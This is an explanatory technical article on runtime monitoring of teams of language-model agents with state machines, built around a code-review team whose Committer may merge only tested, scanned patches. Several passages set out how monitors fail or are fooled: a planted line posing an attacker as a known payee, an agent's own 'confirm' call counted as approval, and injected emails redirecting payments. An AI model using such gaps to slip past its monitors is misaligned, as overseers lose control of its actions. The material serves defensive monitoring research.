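# State-machine models for monitoring teams of language-model agents at run time

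## State machines, monitors and teams of language-model agents

State-machine monitoring is a way of supervising AI agents while they work. An engineer describes the agents as a system that is always in one of a finite number of states and changes state when something observable happens, such as a tool call or a message. A separate program, the monitor, tracks these changes and reports whether they meet a requirement that people wrote in advance. The technique comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science named after a 2001 workshop, with early applications in spacecraft and avionics software. Most of its applications to language models date from 2025 and 2026.

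In this literature, an *agent* is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools or sending messages. A *multi-agent system* is a group of agents that work on a shared task and exchange messages. Zhang, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* that many systems with this label lack the autonomy, social interaction and structured environments that the older theory of multi-agent systems requires. Monitoring requires only that the agents' actions and messages leave a record, and even a fairly rigid team of models can meet this requirement.

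### A code-review team

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, describes a team of four agents. An Orchestrator sends a patch (a proposed code change) to two reviewers, a TestRunner that runs the test suite and a Security agent that looks for vulnerabilities. The reviewers work at the same time and report whenever they have findings. A fourth agent, the Committer, decides whether to merge the patch into the shared code. When a candidate version is ready, the Orchestrator proposes the merge to the Committer in an ordinary message, and the arrival of this message starts the Committer's decision procedure.

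The Committer may merge only under these conditions, judged by the information that has reached it:

- the required tests have passed, and no later failure is visible;
- the security scan has cleared the patch, and no later critical issue is visible;
- both results concern the same version of the patch as the proposal.

The last condition covers a patch that someone changes after it has passed the tests, since the old result does not justify merging the new version. The other two conditions include the word "later" because reviewers revise their assessments. The TestRunner may pass a patch on the required checks and then find a regression in further testing, and the Security agent may clear a patch and then report a vulnerable dependency.

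A filter that inspects one action at a time cannot enforce this rule, because the merge command looks the same in good and bad runs, which differ in the history before it. The Committer may also lack part of that history when it merges, because a failure report can still be on its way. In Bollig's treatment, the Committer has still kept the rule in that case, since it could act only on what it had received.

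### Events, traces and states

An *event* is one recorded step of a run, such as a tool call, a message sent or a message received. A *trace* is the sequence of events in a run. A short trace for the code-review team might consist of the patch going out, the tests starting, the scan starting, the tests passing, the scan clearing the patch, the proposal arriving and the merge.

A *state machine* is a tuple (S, Σ, δ, s₀). S is a finite set of states and Σ is a finite set of events. The transition function δ takes a state and an event and returns the next state. Every run starts in state s₀.

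For example, Bollig gives the TestRunner four possible status values, which can serve as S: pending, checking, passed and failed. Σ can consist of the events "new candidate", "start tests", "tests pass" and "tests fail". Then δ(pending, start tests) = checking, δ(checking, tests pass) = passed and δ(checking, tests fail) = failed. The event "start tests" also leads from passed or failed back to checking, and "new candidate" leads from any state to pending. The start state s₀ is pending. Some combinations should never occur, such as "tests pass" in the state pending. An engineer can send these to an extra error state, so that a report of passing tests without a test run shows up as a departure from the model.

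Two very different conversations can both end in the state "passed". State machines are used because they leave out such differences. The mapping from raw text and data to a finite set of events or states is an *abstraction*, and a monitor cannot react to a distinction that the abstraction leaves out.

The *global state* of a team combines the states of all its agents, the messages in transit and the shared data. The two reviewers alone, with four states each, have 16 joint states. The number of global states grows exponentially with the number of agents, variables and channels, which computer scientists call state explosion.

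### Monitors and verdicts

An *objective* is a requirement on traces that is precise enough for a program to check. Engineers often write objectives in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about the order of events. A *monitor* reads the events of a running system and returns a *verdict*: satisfied, violated or not yet decided. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats checking a trace against a temporal specification as the defining task of runtime verification. Its example of a typical obligation for an agent is that an irreversible action on any object requires a prior approval for that object. The merge rule has the same form but requires two approvals. The object is one version of the patch, and the irreversible action is the merge.

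The monitor can be a state machine too, but its states differ from those of the system it watches. Suppose the TestRunner's status is "checking" when the Committer merges. The merge breaks the rule if the first round of tests is still running, but it is allowed if the required tests have passed and the TestRunner is running additional ones, because an earlier pass remains valid until a failure or a new candidate cancels it. The status is the same in both cases, so the monitor needs its own memory. One bit is enough for the tests. It switches on at "passed", stays on through "checking", and switches off at "failed" or "pending". A second bit does the same for the scan. The two bits have four combinations, so the monitor has five states including "violated".

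That machine still cannot check whether the reviewers examined the version that the Orchestrator proposed. The monitor has to store and compare version identifiers to do this, which is why monitors for realistic agents usually combine a small state machine with stored data.

Until the run ends, the verdict on the merge rule is either "violated" or "not yet decided". A bad merge violates the rule permanently, while a good merge leaves the verdict undecided because a bad one could still follow. By contrast, an objective such as "the Committer eventually answers the first proposal" is satisfied as soon as the Committer answers. Without a deadline, it can't be violated while the run continues, because the answer could still come.

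Some monitors only report, but Bollig's can intervene. The condition is part of the Committer's branching step, so when it is false, the workflow can block the merge or ask a human reviewer to decide.

### Checking every possible run, or the one that happens

An engineer could also try to show beforehand that the team will never make a bad merge. *Model checking* does this by computing whether every possible run of a state machine of the system meets the requirement. For the code-review team, the computation would cover every test outcome, scan outcome and order in which the messages could arrive. A positive result is much stronger than a clean trace, but it applies to the real agents only as far as the model includes everything they can do.

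A run-time monitor gives up this coverage. It examines a single run of the actual system, and it needs no prediction of how the agents will behave. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety requirements for agents, sort the field by the moment of the check:

| Moment of the check | What it needs | What it cannot do | Studies |
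|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | The complete plan or workflow | Cover plans that the agent makes up along the way | 15 |
| At run time | Each action as it comes up, or a few steps ahead | Judge actions that the agent has not yet generated | 8 |
| After the run | The complete trace | Prevent harm during the run | 6 |

The other nine studies have no defined time for their checks, so checks before execution are the largest group, and they do find faults. The survey describes AgentProof, a tool that extracts a workflow graph from agent-framework code and checks it. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy that required a human gate. The tool took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. This is one small study, and Dantas and colleagues give its evidence their lowest rating for certainty. The method also requires a finite graph fixed in advance. For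 the code-review team, it could establish that every path to a merge passes both reviewers, but not that the Security agent will report a vulnerability when there is one.

The language model is the part that is hard to model this way. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, gives three reasons why verifying such models before deployment is impractical: they are stochastic, their developers continually update them, and their internal reasoning is opaque. Each also makes the transition function δ harder to specify. Because the models are stochastic, the same state and event can lead to different next states, so δ must return a set of states or a probability for each. Updates can make earlier estimates of those probabilities wrong. Because the models' reasoning is opaque, nobody can find the possible next states by inspecting the model, as a programmer can by reading source code, and a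 list compiled from past runs may be incomplete.

One cautious response is to assume that the model may do anything at any step. Dantas and colleagues describe a verifier called AgentVerify that takes roughly this approach, treating the language model as a non-deterministic oracle (a component whose answers the check does not predict) inside a finite-state machine. This can give useful proofs about the ordinary code around the model. For example, if a coded gate stands between the Committer and the merge command, a model checker can examine the gate. Without the gate, the check fails because the assumption allows a bad merge, but it does not estimate how likely such a merge is.

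Other recent work also turns to runtime checking for practical reasons. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, rates static verification of a whole system as currently impractical when the system contains a large language model. It presents runtime verification as a complement to the stronger assurance that static verification gives. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses software that checks messages between bargaining agents against concrete conditions as the messages pass, rather than trying to prove properties of the full state space. This is less complete but fits the time limits of a live system.

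A monitor can stop the Committer from merging an untested patch, but it cannot guarantee that the team will ever produce a patch fit to merge, and a hundred runs without a violation do not prove anything about the next one. There is also little evidence about monitoring teams. According to a survey by Dantas and colleagues, two of the best-known run-time systems, AgentSpec (a language for rules that block unsafe actions) and ProbGuard (which estimates the probability of a coming violation), had no evaluation with more than one agent. The two multi-agent verification studies in the survey model the whole system as one single-threaded machine, which removes the concurrency that makes the code-review team difficult. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant papers that the survey lacked.

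### A proposal to model the whole team

The merge rule is one requirement on one small team. *Position* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a position paper first released in February 2025, considers the behaviour of the entire system. It discusses how errors spread when one agent's false statement becomes another agent's input and gains credibility as agents repeat it. Order matters here too. In the paper's example of collaborative planning, the final strategy may depend on which of two agents proposes first, even when everything else is identical.

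The paper's remedy involves measuring agreement between agents, and uncertainty both for each agent and for the system as a whole. *Agreement* here means coherent behaviour across the system together with mutual understanding between the agents. The February version recommends continuous monitoring at run time, with a record of where information and decisions came from, and a moderator that combines symbolic rules with formal verification.

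In a revised version of October 2025, they asked more specifically that developers model the state transitions of the multi-agent system and use that model during the run to monitor system-wide uncertainty, as well as agreement with human objectives and the constraints of the context. They name two guides: automata theory, the mathematics of state machines, and ontology engineering, which produces formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain. They do not build such a model. The paper gives no set of states, transition function or example trace, so it does not specify what would count as a state of high uncertainty or which events would lead into or out of it.

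They also concede to sceptics of formal methods that verification is hard to scale because language models are large, random and hard to interpret, and that verifying the full system is impractical because the interactions between agents change. They cite doubly-efficient debate as a more tractable alternative. In this protocol, models argue over an answer and a lightweight verifier checks only a constant number of critical steps.

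This concession doesn't undermine the request for a state model, because a monitor can use a model to follow one run without any proof about all the others. It is a bigger problem for another item on their list, formal bounds on "knowledge drift", the gradual departure of the agents' reasoning from the facts. If such bounds can't be proved for the full system, they can be proved only for a simplified version, and someone then has to show that the simplification preserves what matters.

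### The order of the work

To turn that request into a working monitor, an engineer starts with the record, because an event that nobody logged cannot appear in any state machine. For the code-review team, the record must include the version of the patch with every test result. The engineer then writes the state machine by hand or learns it from past runs. The next step is to write a specification that turns a sentence such as "merge only what the reviewers have cleared" into an objective that a program can check, and to derive the monitor from that objective. If agents run in parallel, the monitor has to account for the information available to each agent at the time. If the transitions have probabilities, the monitor can also warn that a bad merge is likely before the Committer attempts one. As the team grows, the engineer has to reduce the number of states without losing those that affect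 the verdict. Finally, the engineer tests the monitor on traces with known faults, such as a merge that follows a failed scan, and on sound traces that should raise no alarm.

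## Deciding what to record as a state and an event

The log of a multi-agent run is mostly text: prompts, tool outputs, code and messages between agents. Engineers use two standard abstractions to get events and states from this text. Symbol extraction turns each message into one symbol from a finite alphabet. Predicate abstraction describes the data at a given moment with the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions.

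### From messages to symbols

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) extracts symbols from twelve public datasets of agent runs, using rules with a fixed order of priority. If a message contains a tool call, the symbol is the name of the tool. Otherwise, the symbol comes from an action tag, such as CLICK or TYPE in the logs of web agents, or, if there is no tag, from a command in a block of code. If the message contains none of these, the symbol combines the sender's role with the type of content.

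The resulting alphabets have between 6 and 42 symbols. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the rules sort raw commands into groups such as search, edit and execute, so edits to two different files can produce the same symbol. Each run becomes a sequence of these symbols, and software can later learn the transitions from the sequences.

For a team, the symbols also need to identify the sender. Who_and_When, the only one of the twelve datasets labeled "multi-agent", contains 184 failed runs, and its eight symbols are based on the acting agent's role and the type of action. In the code-review team, "tests passed" is a result when the TestRunner sends it and a secondhand report when the Orchestrator does, but an alphabet without senders has the same symbol for both.

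Cho and colleagues had to write separate rules for each dataset, which required knowledge of each domain. Even plausible rules can misclassify tools. The software in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* classifies tools by keywords in their names. One of its keywords for approvals was "ack", which also matched unrelated tools for the chat service Slack. It also misclassified some read-only lookups as approvals or payments. After the researchers corrected both errors, the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. Its alarm rate on benign runs fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

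An extractor can also discard events. One sequence in STAC, a collection of recorded attacks, consists of four tool calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The same software drops the two read-only calls and records the other two as an approval followed by a destructive action. Its rule requires an approval before any deletion, so the monitor misses the attack. This happens because the software treats the agent's own call to a tool with "confirm" in its name as an approval, and the symbol does not include who approved. Discarding the read-only calls did no harm here.

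Free conversation has no tool names to rely on. *SoK* describes a monitor called TemporalGuard that converts the messages of a conversation into atomic propositions (basic statements that are either true or false), then checks them against rules about the past. If a language model does this conversion, its mistakes add further uncertainty.

### From data to yes-or-no predicates

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, start from the concrete state v, which consists of the values of all variables in the agent and its environment. They choose n predicates p₁, …, pₙ, each of which is true or false of v. The abstract state is the vector

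s(v) = (p₁(v), …, pₙ(v)),

with 1 for true and 0 for false. There are at most 2ⁿ such vectors.

One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The three predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed", which give eight vectors. The violation is (1, 0, 1). If the clock measures time outside the kitchen and resets when the agent returns, the agent can't be in the kitchen with the time limit passed, which removes two vectors and leaves six.

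Wang and colleagues remove impossible combinations of this kind, as well as impossible transitions. In their driving experiments, for example, a car that has collided cannot later reach its destination. Their experiments cover a single household agent and a self-driving system without a language model, and each abstraction took 200 to 250 lines of Python.

The predicates come from the conditions in the safety rule. For the merge rule, five are enough, all judged by what has reached the Committer:

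- a proposal is waiting for a decision;
- the tests have passed, and no later failure or new candidate has cancelled the pass;
- the scan has cleared the patch, and no later critical issue or new candidate has cancelled the clearance;
- the test result concerns the proposed version;
- the scan result concerns the proposed version.

Five predicates give 32 possible vectors, but only 20 can occur. Without a proposal there is no version to compare, and Bollig counts a comparison with a missing value as false, so both version predicates are 0 and four vectors remain. With a proposal, all 16 combinations of the other four predicates can occur. The Committer may merge in only one of the 20 vectors.

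The team can now produce any number of patch versions without adding a state to the model. However, the monitor cannot always compute the next vector from the current one, because how a new proposal changes the version predicates depends on the actual identifiers. The monitor still has to store those identifiers outside the vector.

### The global state of the code-review team

An engineer can write the global state g of the code-review team as

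g = (ℓ_O, ℓ_T, ℓ_S, ℓ_C, M, D),

where the four ℓ are the local states of the Orchestrator, TestRunner, Security agent and Committer, M is the collection of messages in transit, and D is the shared data. A local state combines a status with the data that the agent has stored. The reviewers' status values in this table are Bollig's. The three each for the Orchestrator and the Committer are a minimal choice for illustration.

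| Part of g | Possible status | Example of one moment |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | preparing, reviewing, proposed | proposed, version 2 |
| TestRunner | pending, checking, passed, failed | failed, version 2 |
| Security | pending, scanning, cleared, critical | cleared, version 2 |
| Committer | waiting, deciding, merged | deciding on version 2; latest reports: passed, cleared |
| Messages in transit | | "failed, version 2", from TestRunner to Committer |
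| Shared data | | main branch, still without the patch |

The status values alone have 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, not counting messages or versions. At the moment in the last column, the TestRunner has found a regression, but its report is still in transit and the latest result the Committer has is a pass. If g left out messages in transit, this moment would look the same as one in which the TestRunner had not yet sent its report. But the possible next events differ, because the Committer can receive the report only after the TestRunner has sent it.

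A single event should also update all the values that must stay consistent with each other. When the TestRunner in Bollig's workflow starts on a new candidate, one event stores the new version and resets the status to "pending". If the log used two events and stored the version first, the state between them would pair the new version with the previous version's "passed", and a report sent then would certify untested code.

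*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, a survey by Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), also separates each agent's local state from the system's state, but it defines the system's state more broadly, including the availability of agents and a record of failures. In the table above, a TestRunner that has crashed during a test looks the same as one that is running a long test. This doesn't affect the merge rule, but it would affect a rule that the team must restart a crashed reviewer.

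### Storing knowledge, beliefs and the monitor's own state

The Committer's copy of the latest reports is a simple record of what one agent knows. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, give such knowledge a component of its own. Their paper, from September 2026, responds to the complaint in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* that current systems lack the social side of multi-agent theory. It defines the operational state at time t as

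z_t = (G_t, Σ_t, Π_t, R_t, q_t).

- G_t is the exact symbolic state, including what each agent knows. It could contain the fact that the Committer knows version 2 has passed the tests.
- Σ_t holds uncertain and conditional beliefs, such as how likely a hidden flaw is if the scan found nothing.
- Π_t is the state of the protocol and of resources, such as the remaining budget for tool calls.
- R_t is a searchable memory of past events, messages, rules and evidence, with links to their sources.
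- q_t is the state of the monitor, if the system is following a temporal objective.

When z_t includes q_t, any component that reads all of z_t can distinguish a first round of tests from additional tests after a pass. The TestRunner's status alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Each decision goes through a cycle of nine stages. The system observes the task and the state, retrieves relevant records, assembles a context of limited size and asks the language model for an action in a structured format. A component called the Guard then checks the action. If the Guard denies the action, it returns a diagnosis. Otherwise, the system records the action and updates G_t together before carrying out any effect on the outside world. The last two stages are optional and use the results to train the model.

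The Guard checks the exact state rather than the language model's summary of it. Beliefs inform the language model's proposals but can't replace knowledge. The formal model defines knowledge as probability one, so if a merge requires the Committer to know that the tests have passed, a belief of 99% is not enough.

Nasiri and colleagues specify this architecture but don't implement it. Their proofs cover a much simpler setting, in which pairs of agents call each other and exchange everything they know. That setting has no free-form messages, budgets or monitor. The architecture has a message action, but the paper doesn't define how it changes the state. The code-review team coordinates entirely by messages, so its engineers would have to define those state changes themselves.

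### When the state changes after the check

A recorded state can be correct when the Guard reads it but out of date by the time the agent acts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this as a "time-of-check to time-of-use" vulnerability, in which an agent reads or validates something in one step and acts on it in a later step, after an attacker or another process has changed it. In the code-review team, the Committer might find all its conditions met just before a failure report arrives, then run the merge command based on the earlier check.

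Nasiri and colleagues therefore require the system to check an action and commit the resulting update against the same version of the state. The system can serialise the two operations, so that nothing happens between them, or it can revalidate the action if the state has changed. Suppose a counter goes up with every change to the recorded state. The Guard permits the merge when the counter is at 41, and the failure report then raises it to 42. Before committing the merge, the system detects that the counter has changed, repeats the check and denies the merge.

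The merge happens after the commit, so a crash can still leave the record inconsistent with the repository. The paper therefore also requires a durable record of the intended action, which must be safe to repeat or possible to compensate for. Its formal model does not show that a system can meet these requirements.

Revalidation also depends on a complete record. If a person changes the patch directly in the repository and no event is recorded, the counter stays at 41. One protection is to specify the exact version in the merge command, so that the repository rejects the command if the code has changed.

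### Too little in the state, or too much

The easiest way to get the merge rule wrong is to not record which version of the patch the reviewers examined. Suppose that in one run, version 1 passes the tests, the scan clears it, the Orchestrator proposes it and the Committer merges it. In a second run, the Orchestrator changes the patch after the scan and proposes version 2, which the Committer merges using the results for version 1. If the events contain no versions and the change is not recorded as an event, both runs produce the same sequence of symbols: pass, clear, propose, merge. The monitor then cannot allow the first merge and block the second.

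Adding an event for "patch changed" solves only part of the problem. A late report about version 1 can arrive after that event, and without a version number it looks like a new result for version 2. So every result has to include the version number of the patch it concerns.

At the other extreme, an engineer could put the full text of every message into the state. "All 212 tests passed in 41 seconds" and "All 212 tests passed in 43 seconds" would lead to different states, and almost no state would recur. Nobody could list the transitions by hand, and counts from past runs would be useless because nearly every transition would have a count of one.

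### A test for an abstraction

An abstraction is good enough for an objective if two histories that lead to the same state never need different verdicts, now or later. Write α(h) for the abstract state after history h, and V(h) for the correct verdict on h. The condition is:

if α(h) = α(h′), then V(hw) = V(h′w) for every continuation w.

The test includes the continuation w because the correct verdict on both runs above is "not yet decided" just before the merge. If w is the merge, one run becomes a violation and the other does not, so the abstraction without versions fails. Using the full text of the log as the state passes trivially, since no two histories share a state. An engineer therefore looks for the coarsest abstraction that still passes.

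A single pair of histories can show that an abstraction fails. A practical way to find such a pair is to take a good run and change one fact, such as the version, the sender or the order of two messages. A good fit to past runs does not replace this test. Cho and colleagues tried several levels of detail for their symbols, and at every level the resulting machines could follow at least 99.9% of the steps, on average, in each dataset.

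*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a real pair of runs from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. One run pays a supplier whose account number appeared in the lookup, while the other pays an attacker whose account number appeared only in an email. The tool names are identical, so the state has to include the payee and where its account number came from. When the transfer rule used only action types, it flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of benign runs in recordings of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Exempting known payees reduced false alarms to 24.0% of benign runs, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged to 70.0%.

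A monitor can be fooled if it doesn't check where a fact came from. The researchers planted one line, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker as a known payee, and 94% of the flagged banking runs no longer raised an alarm. When they changed the rule to accept an account number only from the result of a lookup the agent had made, the planted line never worked. The old and new rules performed identically on runs without planted lines, so tests of an abstraction have to include runs with tampered data. For the code-review team, this means taking the tested version from the test tool's output, because any agent can write "version 2 passed" in a message.

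To predict violations rather than just detect them, an abstraction must also ensure that histories sharing a state have the same probability of each possible future. Wang and colleagues warn that a coarse abstraction can fail this requirement and bias the estimated probabilities, and that their statistical guarantees don't cover the resulting error.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes twelve fields for every event. Five describe the action: its actor, tool, type, object and recipient. The other seven give the time, the source of the data, its trust domain (which separates trusted tool results from message text), identifiers for the session and any approval, and the states before and after the event. None of the three benchmarks in the study has real timestamps or structured states, and at most 1.2% of the runs in any of them contain an explicit approval. Better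 logging alone would not add approvals to AgentDojo's runs, because the user sends a single message at the start and has no later turn in which to approve anything.

In the code-review team, the object field would hold the version of the patch. But the schema comes from work on single agents and has no field that links the receipt of a message to its sending. Bollig's model requires that link to determine which messages are still in transit. Because the model allows messages to arrive out of order, a team's log should also give every message its own identifier.

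## Writing the state machine or learning it from past runs

After choosing the events and states, an engineer still has to define the transition function. The engineer can write it by hand and run the agents under its control. A language model can generate the whole machine from a description of the task. For an existing team, software can learn a machine from the logs of past runs.

The choice affects what a monitor can rely on. If a written machine controls the agents, the program that runs them always holds the current state, and the agents can make only the moves that the machine allows. A learned machine only describes past behaviour, so the monitor has to work out the current state from events, and the agents may do something that no past run contains.

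### Writing the machine by hand

In *StateFlow*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote state machines for tasks such as answering questions from a database. Their database machine has six states: Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. In Init, the program lists the tables. In each later state except End, the language model receives a short instruction specific to that state, such as to explore the tables or write a query.

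The result of the model's command determines the next state. An error message leads to Error. From Solve, Verify or Error, a successful command that describes a table leads to Solve, and a successful query leads to Verify. In Verify, the model judges its own answer and can submit it. The program recognises most of these results by matching strings. If the text varies too much for that, a language model can decide which transition applies. A counter limits the number of transitions so that a run can't loop forever.

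With GPT-3.5, this machine solved 63.7% of the database tasks, compared with 50.7% for ReAct, a method that covers the whole task with one long prompt. It also cost about a fifth as much. Removing the Error state lowered the success rate to 58.8%, and removing the Observe state lowered it to 57.8%. The models are long outdated, but the design still has an advantage for monitoring because nobody has to reconstruct the state from the log.

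A state's meaning still depends on the transition rules. A successful query leads to Verify even if it answers the wrong question. In a household text game that Wu and colleagues also tested, most failed runs ended in the state Pick, in which the agent searches for an object. Some of these agents kept revisiting the same locations, and a monitor that tracked only the state would have recorded Pick the whole time.

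Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs people who understand the task well. The code-review team's merge rule is simple enough for an engineer to write into the state machine. The engineer can make the merge command available in only one state and let the machine enter that state only when both results are valid for the proposed version. The Committer then can't break the rule, as long as it has no other access to the repository.

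### Generating the machine from a task description

*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) uses a language model to do the design work. The model first designs the agents from a general description of a type of task, giving each a name, a prompt and a set of tools. It then designs the states. Each state has an instruction, one agent that works on it, and a list of "listeners", the agents that receive its output. The model also writes, in ordinary language, the conditions for leaving each state.

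During the run, a *condition verifier* checks the working agent's output against these conditions. The verifier is a second language model with the same prompt as the agent, plus the list of conditions. If the output meets one of them, the machine moves to the corresponding state, which may be an earlier one, so a tester that finds a bug can send the work back to the programmer. If the output meets none of them, the machine stays in the same state (a *null transition*) and the agent tries again with feedback from the verifier. The run fails if it exceeds a maximum number of interactions before reaching a final state.

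The first designs have too many states, so another language model compares every pair of states and merges two if their agents' roles are not distinct enough, until no pair is left to merge. With GPT-4o, the resulting teams passed 17 of 20 checks on five small software projects, such as a game of Snake. MetaGPT, a human-designed team, passed 7. The generated teams passed 13 without merging and 7 without transitions back to earlier states. Twenty checks is a small sample, but returning to earlier states clearly mattered in these projects.

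The experiments measured how well the multi-agent teams did their tasks, which doesn't show whether the generated machines would work well as monitors. In a generated machine, the state "tests passed" may mean only that a language model judged the tests to have passed. Since the verifier has the same prompt as the agent it checks, the two may also share a misunderstanding. The code-review team could avoid relying on a model's judgment by basing the transition on the test tool's output.

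A language model that merges states by role might also combine the TestRunner's state with the Security agent's, because both agents review patches. The team could then leave the combined "review" state with one result missing, and the state would not show which one. Before using a generated machine for monitoring, an engineer should look for pairs of histories that end in the same state but need different verdicts.

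Each state also has only one working agent, so the agents take turns, and a team whose two reviewers work at the same time doesn't fit the machine. Zhang and colleagues show that fixed pipelines, debates in rounds and teams with an orchestrator that picks the next agent are special cases of it.

### Building a machine from traces

The code-review team already runs and produces logs. Cho and colleagues, whose rules for turning messages into symbols supply the events, build a machine from such logs in three steps. They call a symbol an *activity*. Their own small example is one run of a coding agent:

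user, search, edit, search, execute.

The first step arranges all runs in a *prefix tree*, where runs share a path until they first differ. The example run gives a root and five further nodes in a line. A second run consisting of user, search and execute would share the first two of those five nodes and then branch off. The tree can replay the recorded runs and their beginnings, but not a run with one more round of editing.

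The second step merges all nodes that the same activity leads to. The two search nodes become one state, which leaves five states and five transitions:

| State | Possible next activities |
|---|---|
| start | user |
| user | search |
| search | edit, execute |
| edit | search |
| execute | none |

The machine now contains a loop between search and edit. Although it was built from one recorded run, it accepts runs with any number of editing rounds, including a run that goes from search to execute without editing anything.

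The third step removes every transition that occurs only once in the collection, unless it is the only way out of its state. This makes sense only for large collections. If the example run were the whole collection, the step would remove a transition out of search, and the machine could no longer replay the run it was learned from.

This filter removes rare transitions whether or not the agents are allowed to make them, so the monitor can miss violations and raise false alarms. Suppose the Committer merged a patch directly after a failed test. If this happened once in the past runs, the filter removes the transition, and the monitor would flag the next such merge. If it happened twice, the transition stays, and the monitor would accept the next such merge. A legitimate emergency rollback that happened only once can also be removed, causing a false alarm the next time.

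The finished machine has one state per activity plus the start state, so |Q| = |A| + 1, where Q is the set of states and A is the set of activities. It is deterministic because an activity always leads to the state of the same name. The machine is essentially a table of which activities have directly followed which. This is known as a directly-follows graph in process mining, the field that reconstructs business processes from logs.

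In their conference abstract, Cho and colleagues called the machine "provably minimal". In the current version of the paper, they claim only that it is compact and deterministic. The machine in the example is not minimal, because user and edit can both lead only to search. Merging these two states would produce a four-state machine that accepts exactly the same runs.

### How many runs are enough

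A transition that never occurs in the collection can't appear in the machine. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs make such a gap unlikely. Suppose that the complete machine has r transitions and that each occurs in a run with probability at least p_min. The chance that N independent runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p_min)^N, which is no more than e^(−N·p_min). The chance of missing any of the r transitions is at most r times as large. Keeping this below a chosen probability δ (not the transition function here) requires

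N ≥ (1/p_min) ln(r/δ).

For SWE-agent, with r = 51, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × ln(1020), or 693 runs. Real runs are not fully independent, which raises the requirement by a measured average of about 11%.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on p_min, which nobody can determine from the logs because a very rare transition may be absent from them. If the rarest transition occurs in one run out of 10,000, the same formula gives about 69,300 runs. Violations of safety rules are often about this rare.

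The bound also covers only the first two steps. It ensures that every transition occurs at least once, but the filter removes most transitions that occur only once. By the same reasoning, seeing each transition in at least two runs takes about 920 runs instead of 693.

In the SWE-agent data, the machine could follow 99% of the steps in new runs after learning from 240 runs, but it was still incomplete, because rare commands kept adding states until about run 1,200.

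### What the learned machines could replay

Cho and colleagues tested the method on their twelve datasets, which cover coding, customer service and the use of websites, desktops and phones, among other tasks. They learned the machines from 80% of the runs and replayed the rest. They measured *replay fitness*, the share of steps in a run that the machine can follow. The machines had 7 to 43 states, and average fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset. On the four datasets they timed, replaying a run took at most 0.015 milliseconds, which is fast enough for use at run time.

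They compared the method with other learning algorithms. RPNI (1992) is designed to learn from negative examples as well, meaning sequences the system cannot or must not produce. Alergia (1994) needs only recorded runs. It merges two nodes of the prefix tree if a statistical test finds no difference in what follows them. The table gives the number of states on five of the datasets, with replay fitness in brackets.

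| Dataset | Runs | Merge by last activity | RPNI | Alergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who_and_When (multi-agent) | 184 | 9 (1.000) | 971 (0.984) | 12 (1.000) |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 25 (0.999) | 59,510 (0.646) | 35 (0.999) |
| WebArena (websites) | 8,337 | 25 (1.000) | 382 (1.000) | 149 (1.000) |
| GUI-Odyssey (phones) | 7,735 | 7 (1.000) | 21,255 (0.929) | 24 (0.999) |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1,824 | 43 (1.000) | 63,897 (0.491) | 75 (0.999) |

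Without negative examples, RPNI merged very little and left the original prefix tree nearly unchanged. A 120-second limit also cut its merging short on most datasets. The comparison therefore shows that RPNI is unsuitable for ordinary agent logs, but not how well it performs when given the negative examples it was designed to use. Alergia was a more serious competitor to the simpler method, matching its fitness with one to six times as many states.

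A state machine can achieve high fitness by accepting every sequence. EDSM, another algorithm that relies on negative examples, produced a machine with a single state that accepts any sequence, and its fitness was a perfect 1.000. Cho and colleagues therefore also replayed runs with their events shuffled, and their machines rejected at least 99.9% of these runs.

Shuffling a long run produces many impossible pairs of adjacent events, so this test is fairly easy. Deleting one event is a harder test, and more relevant to the merge rule, because skipping the tests leaves an event missing from the run. On the three customer-service datasets, the machines rejected between 61% and 80% of runs with one event deleted and accepted the rest.

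The customer-service data also include runs of four 2025 language models on the same tasks: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single state machine replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of a run more than the model does.

That machine, however, was built from runs of all four models. Machines built from one model's runs replayed runs of the other models with scores of 0.962 on airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. These scores suggest that the models largely share a structure, but if a team replaced its model, the machine would lack some of the new model's transitions. This would probably cause extra alarms until the machine had learned from runs of the new model.

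### What recorded runs leave open

Logs contain only positive examples, meaning sequences that actually occurred. Cho and colleagues point out that this limits every learning method. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no method can identify every possible state machine from positive examples alone, even with unlimited data.

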